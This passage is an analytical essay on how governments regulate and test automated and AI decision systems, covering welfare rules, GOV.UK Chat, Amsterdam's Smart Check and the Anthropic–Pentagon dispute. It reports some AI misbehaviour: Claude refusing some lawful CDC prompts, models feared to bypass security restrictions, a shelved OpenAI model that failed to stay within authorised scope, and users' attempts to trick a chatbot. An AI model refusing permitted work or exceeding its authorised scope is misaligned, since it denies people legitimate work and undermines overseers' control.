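Australia has focused on openness since Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and publish the underlying rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies in Australia must disclose the use of computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. Claimants will be able to learn from these policies that an office uses such programs, but not whether a program decided their own case.

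### Duties to stop

American agencies have the most explicit duty to switch a system off. If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. Agencies also need a plan to stop using AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until they have fixed the problem. They had until 3 April 2026, a year after the memorandum came out, to document compliance.

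An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system if complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground could reward poor planning. An agency that had dismissed its experienced officers might be unable to process claims without the software, and could cite this as a reason to keep using it. The chief AI officer has to report each waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

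Article 26 of the AI Act will require a public body to suspend a high-risk system and tell the provider and the regulator if the body has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, but the April 2023 text does not expressly require them to switch off a failing system.

In each case, the body using the system usually has to notice the problem first. A department determined to carry on, as Australia's was after its tribunal defeats, could decide that performance was still "appropriate". *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes sunset clauses for high-risk systems. Approval would expire on a fixed date, which would move the burden of proof from the system's critics to the department using it.

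### One refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose that software reads a woman's application for a disability benefit and her medical records, concludes that she can work, and sends her a refusal. No officer has opened her file. The EU, American and Canadian rules require a person at different points:

| | Before the software goes live | Before the refusal takes effect | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
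| EU | Trained overseers with the power to intervene (from December 2027) | An officer who takes a real part, unless a law authorises automated refusals | Normally a reviewer, under that law's safeguards |
| US | An independent reviewer in the agency and an official who accepts the risk | Nobody in particular | A reviewer, "when appropriate" |
| Canada | An expert reviewer at Level II or above, and a senior official's approval at Level III or above | An officer at Levels III and IV | Whoever hears appeals under existing law |

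In the EU, the office would almost certainly need a law that authorises automated refusals. It could not realistically rely on her consent, because someone who needs the money is hardly free to say no. Since the software uses her medical records, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest and protect her rights. Without such a law, the refusal would be illegal even if it were correct. The AI Act will add overseers, but they might only monitor overall patterns of refusals and never see her case.

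M-25-21 would not prevent the refusal if the agency had completed the required tests and paperwork. Other laws might, since disability programmes have their own rules about who assesses medical evidence. She could also ask for a hearing, but the Social Security Act gives her that right whether a person or a computer program refused her.

In Canada, whether the refusal is allowed depends on the project's level, which the questionnaire determines. The directive describes Level III decisions as having effects that "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing", which fits the loss of a disability income. At that level the refusal would break the rules, because no person made the final decision. If precautions had lowered the project to Level II, the software could refuse her by itself, as long as the department explained the decision and told her how to challenge it.

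If an officer approved the refusal after 72 seconds without opening the file, very little would change for the woman. In the EU, the decision would probably still count as solely automated, because the officer added nothing to it. In the United States, the agency would have the same duties as before. In Canada, the department could say that a person had made the final decision, and she would have little basis for disputing that under the April 2023 text. She would have a better argument under the 2024 wording, which requires a person to review the recommendation for accuracy.

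### Do public bodies comply?

There is much less evidence about whether offices follow these rules than about what the rules require. Canadian departments must publish their impact assessments, and American agencies must publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers. These records can show that a department filled in the forms, but not how carefully officers read the files. A department that wrongly thinks the rules don't cover its software won't publish these records at all.

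The OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security* reports survey data on how governments decide which AI systems to invest in. Of 22 EU countries, 15 said that political or executive directives played a part, 9 cited evidence of possible savings or efficiency, and 6 had no specific criteria. The answers from 18 other countries were similar. The data do not measure compliance, and they cover 2023 and 2024, before many of the rules applied. But an impact assessment is supposed to set out a system's expected benefits, and fewer than half of these governments reported using evidence of savings or efficiency to choose systems. The OECD also found that social security bodies in France and Italy were mostly still testing and piloting AI, so the rules for full-scale use have had little testing there.

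Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that the UK public sector has more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion, and argues that nobody subjects the systems to meaningful scrutiny. The figures show how much is at stake, but not how many of the systems have gone without proper checks.

### Do the rules block useful services?

In a memorandum, Vought tells American agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. But the memorandum keeps the risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems and waivers that the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes as the framework of the Biden administration's 2024 policy. Two administrations with very different attitudes to regulation have therefore accepted that agencies should assess the riskiest uses of AI before adopting them.

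Teodorescu and colleagues complain instead that vague rules deter investment because companies can't tell what would make them liable. A supplier that has to achieve "appropriate" accuracy doesn't know whether 95% is enough. They are arguing for clearer rules rather than fewer, since they propose more standardisation, including published fairness measures and audits.

The claim that the rules block useful services is weak for most simple uses. Canada's directive doesn't cover software that checks whether a form is complete, or chatbots that direct people to government websites. The claim is stronger for approvals, because at Level III a person has to make every final decision, even when a claimant obviously qualifies for a benefit. In that case, requiring an officer's signature only makes the claimant wait longer. Mistaken awards cost public money, and recovering them later can cause hardship,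 but they seldom do as much harm as mistaken refusals. Letting software approve clear cases and sending every possible refusal to an officer would keep most of the protection with less delay.

### Do they permit nominal review?

Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both EU laws pay too little attention to the quality of human oversight. The evidence supports her, since the physicians who missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages were qualified and had the authority to make changes.

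The GDPR can encourage weak review. An office that has no legal authority to automate decisions can add an officer to each one and say that the decisions are no longer solely automated. The office then saves more money if the officer spends less time on each decision. The UK's reform reduces this incentive for decisions that don't use sensitive data, because an office can automate them openly and provide the safeguards afterwards. The incentive remains for disability claims, which use health data.

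In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published a report on how to make human oversight of automated decisions meaningful. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* notes that the report is not legally binding. More guidance of this kind would help offices that want to do oversight well, but an office that wants oversight to be a formality can agree with all of it and still give its officers 400 cases a day.

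Canada's proposed record of overrides would be harder to satisfy with token reviews. Suppose tests show that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and the record shows that officers overrule it in 1%. Even if every override is right, the officers are catching only a fifth of the errors, far below the 73% that made checked software worth using in the earlier example. A regulator could work this out from two published figures without judging whether anyone's review was "meaningful".

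## How can a public service set its own limit and revise it?

None of these rules specifies how often software may be wrong, so a public service has to choose its own limit and adjust it as results come in. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, launched a chatbot called GOV.UK Chat after more than two years of trials. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating, tried it on real applicants, and then abandoned it.

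### How GDS tested its chatbot

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the chatbot works. Software searches the guidance on gov.uk for passages that match the meaning of a question and passes them to a language model made by Anthropic. The model writes an answer from these passages and links to the pages it used.

In late 2023 GDS let hundreds of invited people try an early version. Nearly 70% found its answers useful, but the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that they were not accurate enough for a government website. GDS was right not to launch on the strength of the first result, because users know whether an answer helped them but often can't tell whether it was correct. It then widened access in stages:

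| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Website pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unannounced release in the app, from 26 March 2026 | over 7,800 | over 15,000 |

The unannounced release gave GDS seven weeks to watch how people used the chatbot before the official launch on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed as well as in the pilot, but gives no new figure. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, all of whom could choose whether to use the chatbot. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental.

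### What 90% accuracy means

The chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% before launch, according to the Government Digital Service. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, so an answer that covers only half the question fails. The ODI's scoring was less strict, and an answer could omit an appeal deadline and still get full marks.

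GDS's staff scored 1,084 answers by hand in the website pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. If assessors find that 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen answers are accurate, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 1.9\%$$

The true figure for similar questions is then probably between 88% and 92%. That range is narrow enough to show an improvement on 76%, though different groups of users may have asked easier or harder questions.

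The assessors can learn very little about rare, severe errors from the same sample. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells someone that she can't claim a benefit in 1 answer out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain no such errors 37% of the time. If the assessors found three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would still run from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Over the 15,000 questions of the first seven weeks, that range amounts to between about 9 and 130 severe errors.

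The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, then out of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

People outside government soon found some serious errors. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). It said no, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The tax expert Dan Neidle asked how a pay rise from £99,000 would affect tax-free childcare (LBC, *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*). The chatbot answered that the scheme had no upper income limit, although it has a well-known limit of £100,000.

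LITRG's accuracy figure for tax was below 90%, but it asked few questions, and critics tend to choose difficult ones. These tests don't refute GDS's score. However, they show that GDS's 10% of inaccurate answers includes some that could cost people a great deal and others that only leave out a detail, and the score counts them equally.

The user bears most of that cost. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* points out that someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. They probably couldn't use the chatbot's error as an excuse, because the app repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance.

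### What the chatbot may not do

GDS limited the chatbot's task as well as the number of people who could use it. The chatbot doesn't give advice, and it declines questions unrelated to government. It offers no translations, because the government can't yet guarantee their accuracy. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record, adds that the chatbot makes no decisions and takes no action for users.

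Several guards enforce these limits. A simple program rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. The language model then sorts questions by type, and after it writes an answer, a language model checks it for advice or unsuitable language. During the pilots, the guards stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick the chatbot into giving improper answers, though according to the transparency record, nobody can guarantee this will continue.

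The ban on advice has been harder to enforce than the ban on action. A reporter for Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the chatbot refused to answer even after she reworded the question. Yet when LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment, the chatbot began its answer with "no", which was wrong for anyone whose other income took them over £35,000. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would have taken it as advice. Whether a sentence counts as advice is a matter of judgement, and a language model can get it wrong. But even when the chatbot misjudges a question, it can't stop anyone's payment, because GDS hasn't connected it to a system that would let it do so.

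### Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

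The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to give each application a risk score, and sent those above 0.56 for investigation. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also chose a type of model that shows how each piece of information affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city wanted the model to treat groups equally, but there are many ways to measure that. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

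| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but when the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports explains that if faulty applications are more common in one group than another, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on others.

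In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few public bodies do before introducing such a system, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

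To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. They gave faulty applications less weight if they came from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight if they came from people with Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applications with nothing wrong. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

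The results did not last. In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that should have been flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project.

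### Why the tests had looked better than the pilot

Investigators had found a problem in more than half of the files used for training, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary cases. Suppose exactly half of the training files and 7% of ordinary applications really deserved investigation, and the model's scores were accurate probabilities for the training files. An application that scored 0.56 would then have these odds of deserving investigation in ordinary use:

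$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07 / 0.93}{0.5 / 0.5} \approx 0.096$$

That is a probability of about 9%, so a threshold that looked sensible in training would have flagged many innocent people for investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The 95% margin of error on that difference of 2.2 percentage points would be about 3.1 points, so a model that treated men and women identically could have produced it. The pilot may therefore have been too small to show whether the model was biased or fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and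 wanted about 12 more months to improve and test it.

The two accounts of the investigation also differ on whether people reviewed applications alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each one. Lighthouse Reports says the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If so, the city had to compare the model's results with caseworkers' results on earlier applications, which may have been easier or harder to screen.

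Ending the pilot was reasonable even if the bias was partly chance, because the model led to more people being investigated without finding faulty applications much more reliably. But the city then went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Its public register also needs correcting, because the entry in the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that it selects applications better than staff do.

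### Choosing tolerable error rates

A benefits office that wants software to write its letters could borrow from both cities' work. It should start as Amsterdam did, by measuring its own staff's work. Reviewers would score a random sample of officers' letters and the software's drafts by the same standard, without knowing which were which.

GDS's published results lack this baseline. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". That may be true, but GDS compared the chatbot with other AI assistants, not with helpline staff. According to the transparency record, no comparable process existed before. But DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, so GDS could put the same questions to a helpline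 and score the replies.

Next, the office needs a list of possible errors and a tolerable rate for each. The earlier decision rule gave every error the same harm $H$. If errors of kind $i$ occur with probability $p_i$ and do harm $H_i$, unchecked letters are worthwhile when:

$$\Big(1-\sum p_i\Big)B - \sum p_i H_i > V \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum p_i\,(B + H_i) < B - V$$

With the earlier values of 10 points for a correct output and 6 for one that staff handle, errors may use up at most 4 points per letter. The office might divide them like this:

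| Error in a letter | Harm | Tolerable rate | Points used per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confusing sentence | 5 | 5% | 0.8 |
| The wrong weekly rate | 100 | 1% | 1.1 |
| A false statement that the claimant can't appeal | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1.0 |

This uses 2.9 of the 4 points and leaves a margin in case the office has underestimated some of the harms. If the false statement about appeals appeared in 0.2% of letters, it would use up all 4 points by itself. The software's overall accuracy would be about 94% in both cases, so the office could not decide whether to use the software from that figure alone.

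### Testing and starting small

To show that the worst error occurs in fewer than 1 letter in 2,000, the office needs about 6,000 letters without one, by the rule of three. It can collect this evidence while officers still read every draft before it goes out. At 50,000 letters a year, that would take about six weeks if the officers caught every error. If their detection rate is $d$, the chance that they report no severe errors in $n$ letters is $(1-pd)^n$, and the office needs:

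$$n \approx \frac{3}{pd}$$

With $p$ at 0.05% and $d$ at 30%, this is 20,000 letters, or nearly five months. An office that assumed its officers caught everything would stop checking far too soon. It could estimate $d$ by planting known errors among the drafts, as described earlier.

If the results are good, the office could let routine letters, such as change-of-address confirmations, go out unread while officers continue to read refusals. It should expand its use of AI in only one way at a time, so that if errors increase it knows why. GDS did roughly this when it gave more people access to the chatbot without giving the chatbot more to do. GDS is now experimenting with AI agents that would act on a user's behalf. The 90% score for answering questions doesn't show how often such an agent would submit the wrong form, so agents would need their own tests and, at first, their own small pilot.

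### Deciding in advance when to expand or stop

Suppose that after launch the office has someone check 250 randomly chosen letters a month. At the tolerable total of about 6%, it should expect 15 letters with errors. It could agree in advance to return to checking every letter if the sample contains 24 or more with errors. If the true rate were still 6%, a sample would reach 24 by chance about once in five years. If the error rate doubled, the office would have a 90% chance of noticing within a month.

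Severe errors need a different rule because the sample will seldom contain any. Even if they became ten times as common as the office tolerates, a sample of 250 letters would include two or more only about a third of the time. It helps to check the kinds of letters where such errors are likely. If they occur only in refusals, and refusals are a tenth of all letters, checking 250 refusals will find as many severe errors as checking 2,500 letters of all kinds. At ten minutes a letter, checking the general sample and the 250 refusals would take about 83 hours a month, or 60% of one officer's time. The office should also investigate every severe error that a claimant reports.

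Expanding the use of the software should require stronger evidence than continuing it. Over six months, the office would check 1,500 random letters. It might extend the software to new kinds of letter only if no more than 73 had errors, which would put the whole 95% confidence interval for the error rate below 6%. If somewhat more had errors, the office would keep its current use of the software and continue collecting evidence.

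Amsterdam's officials disagreed about what to do when their results fell between clear success and clear failure. If they had decided before the pilot how large a difference between groups they would accept and how many applications they needed to test for it, they could have known then whether 1,600 were enough. A rule like this also keeps officials from dropping a useful system over one embarrassing mistake.

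When the model changes, the software should go back to an earlier stage until it passes the tests again. GDS designed its system to move to new models as they appear. The October 2025 transparency record names Claude Sonnet 4, and any later model needs its own score.

### Pressures against withdrawal

A written rule is no use if the office doesn't have the staff to follow it. If it lets experienced officers go because the software writes the letters, there will be nobody to resume checking when the monthly sample contains 24 errors. The British government says in DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) that helplines will stay open to those who need them. Murray says that cutting staff is not the purpose of GOV.UK Chat, though he also says departments have targets for staff numbers. If the chatbot took over half of a helpline's calls and the department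 halved the staff, switching the chatbot off would double the calls for each remaining person. The department could avoid this by keeping enough staff, or people it could quickly bring back from other work, until the chatbot had gone a year or two without a withdrawal.

Contracts can have the same effect. If an office has agreed to pay for 50,000 letters a year for five years, it saves nothing by reducing the number and has to pay officers as well. It would be better to pay per letter, with the right to suspend the service when the agreed trigger is reached. Amsterdam built Smart Check largely with its own staff, so no large supplier stood to lose a contract when the city stopped. The city spent roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which is a lot for an abandoned project but much less than the savings it had hoped for.

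An office overstates its savings if it doesn't count the time spent checking. Suppose software cuts the time an officer spends writing a letter from 12 minutes to 2, but she then needs 8 minutes to check it against the file. The office saves 2 minutes per letter, not 10. With 50,000 letters a year, it might announce a saving of 8,300 hours when the real one is under 1,700.

GOV.UK Chat leaves checking to the public. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and the user is then asked to confirm it on the linked pages. If she could have found the right page in three minutes without the app and spends two minutes checking, she saves less than one minute. If she doesn't check, she saves nearly three, but the request to check hasn't protected her. The government can't count the full saving and also rely on users' checks as a safeguard. It could find out which assumption is closer to the truth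 by measuring how often people open the links.

Political pressure can also lead an office to stop a pilot. After the childcare benefits scandal, Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Nobody had to justify the caseworkers' bias in the same way, because it predated the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called ending the pilot "a bit like no decision". To make it a real decision, the city would have had to hold its caseworkers to the standard the model had failed, and say what it would do if they failed too.

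## Who may decide that a system is not reliable enough for a use?

Amsterdam and GDS each set limits on software they were using themselves, so nobody disputed their right to do so. Who should decide is less clear when the company that makes a system wants a limit and the public body using it does not. The American company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have been fighting over such a limit since early 2026.

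### Two limits, two kinds of reason

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

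Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without any human involvement, might one day prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving its reliability. This is a clear case of the argument from limited reliability, since an attack on the wrong person is irreversible and, without human oversight, no errors are detected. Good enough evidence that the system was reliable would remove the objection.

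Amodei's objection to mass surveillance is based on rights. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable system would do this better, which would strengthen the objection. Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability in emails to the Pentagon, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but fixing that problem would not resolve the objection based on rights.

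The weapons limit may not be purely about reliability either. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops. If he meant that they would hit the wrong targets more often than soldiers do, tests could in principle prove him wrong. But he may have meant that a person ought to decide whether to kill, which no test could disprove, for much the same reasons that Susienka gives about other grave decisions.

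His statement gives neither Claude's error rate nor the rate that would be good enough, so outsiders can't check his judgement or tell when the limit should end. One reason to take it seriously anyway is that Anthropic had money to lose, including an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Toropin and O'Brien (2026) report in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* that the Republican senator Thom Tillis said that when a company resists a market opportunity for fear of the consequences, "you should listen to them". But a reputation for caution may have commercial value too. The dispute did not stop Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

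### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want either of the disputed uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called such surveillance illegal, but he objected to letting a company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". So the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

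The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, defends the Pentagon's side on democratic grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It holds that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This point is strong because voters can replace a president but not Amodei. Amodei accepts part of it, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's two exceptions concern only broad areas of use.

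The distinction is smaller than he suggests, because a ban on an area of use rules out every operation that depends on it. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

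Leaving the limits to the law also has problems. A use can be lawful even if the system is bad at it, so a promise to obey the law doesn't settle whether the system is reliable enough. The law's protection also depends on the people who interpret it. In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation, Toropin and O'Brien report. That month he said he didn't want military lawyers to act as "roadblocks". However, the Pentagon does not depend on Anthropic's word about reliability, because it and cloud companies test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before anyone uses it in operations.

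### Is a model that refuses a lawful task unreliable?

If reliability means doing the given task correctly, a model that refuses a lawful task has failed at it, whatever its maker's reasons. How much this matters depends on whether a person can take over in time. An officer can write a benefits letter that software refuses to draft, but there may be no time to step in if it refuses to fire at an incoming missile. According to Military Times, Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, expressed concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

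There is little evidence that Claude would do this. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for national security work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to another supplier. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the operation.

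The two courts that heard the dispute also emphasised different facts about how Anthropic can limit Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. A new refusal could affect an operation only if Anthropic trained it into a later model and the Pentagon missed it in testing. The tests would probably reveal a common refusal, but they could easily miss one that happened only in situations the testers had not thought of.

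They would be just as likely to miss a mistake about a target, so the Pentagon's argument starts to support Anthropic's. International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic* reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not assess Claude as it would hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas described the model as "unpredictable" at the appeal hearing in May. It is hard to see how anyone could predict when a model will fire at the wrong people if nobody can predict when it will refuse to fire.

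The government could reply that a supplier's intentions matter more when tests can't settle the question. That is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

### An ultimatum and two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

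Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco (27 August) | D.C. Circuit, Washington (25 September) |
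|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on sabotage of defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

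Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had a back door into installed models, but still said it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government was making an example of a critic. She also blocked Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, but confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

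The Pentagon had good reason to expect that Anthropic would not agree to unrestricted use, because Anthropic had said so repeatedly. That is different from fearing that Anthropic would secretly break an agreement. Lin saw no basis for that fear, but the D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept it.

Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the Associated Press reports in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk, she argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats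 such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation.

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

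The court had still not ruled on the request when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November. Morse expects a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

Henderson's objection also matters for reliability, because an agency learns about a product's weaknesses partly from the company that made it. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, but their silence is not evidence that their models work better. If a company can lose all its defence business by admitting a weakness, fewer companies will admit one. Thirty-eight people who work at AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's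 risks. The Pentagon must still be able to buy elsewhere, and that also costs a candid supplier money. But the February ban went much further, because it also covered contractors' non-defence dealings with Anthropic.

### When a developer holds back its own model

A developer has a much simpler claim to authority over a product it has not released. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

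OpenAI could enforce its decision without anyone's cooperation because customers had no access to the model. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude, so its contractual limits work only if the Pentagon keeps to them. But withholding a model also blocks safer uses. A benefits office that wanted GPT-6.1 Astra only to draft letters couldn't have used it, even though a model with no access to payments could do little harm there by exceeding its authority. Anthropic's two exceptions, by contrast, left the Pentagon free to use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

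Both companies relied on their own knowledge of their models, and outsiders could do little to check whether either was too cautious. Outsiders have more reason to worry when a developer decides that a model is ready, because the developer profits from the release and other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong. A decision to hold back deserves more deference because it usually goes against the developer's immediate financial interest. However, a company could also cite safety to excuse a product that was late or too expensive to run.

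Governments can overrule a developer that thinks its models are ready. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared the models could bypass their security restrictions. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the administration lifted the controls a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on guardrails. Within four months, Anthropic and the government had each argued for more restraint than the other thought necessary.

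### What each decision-maker knows and gains

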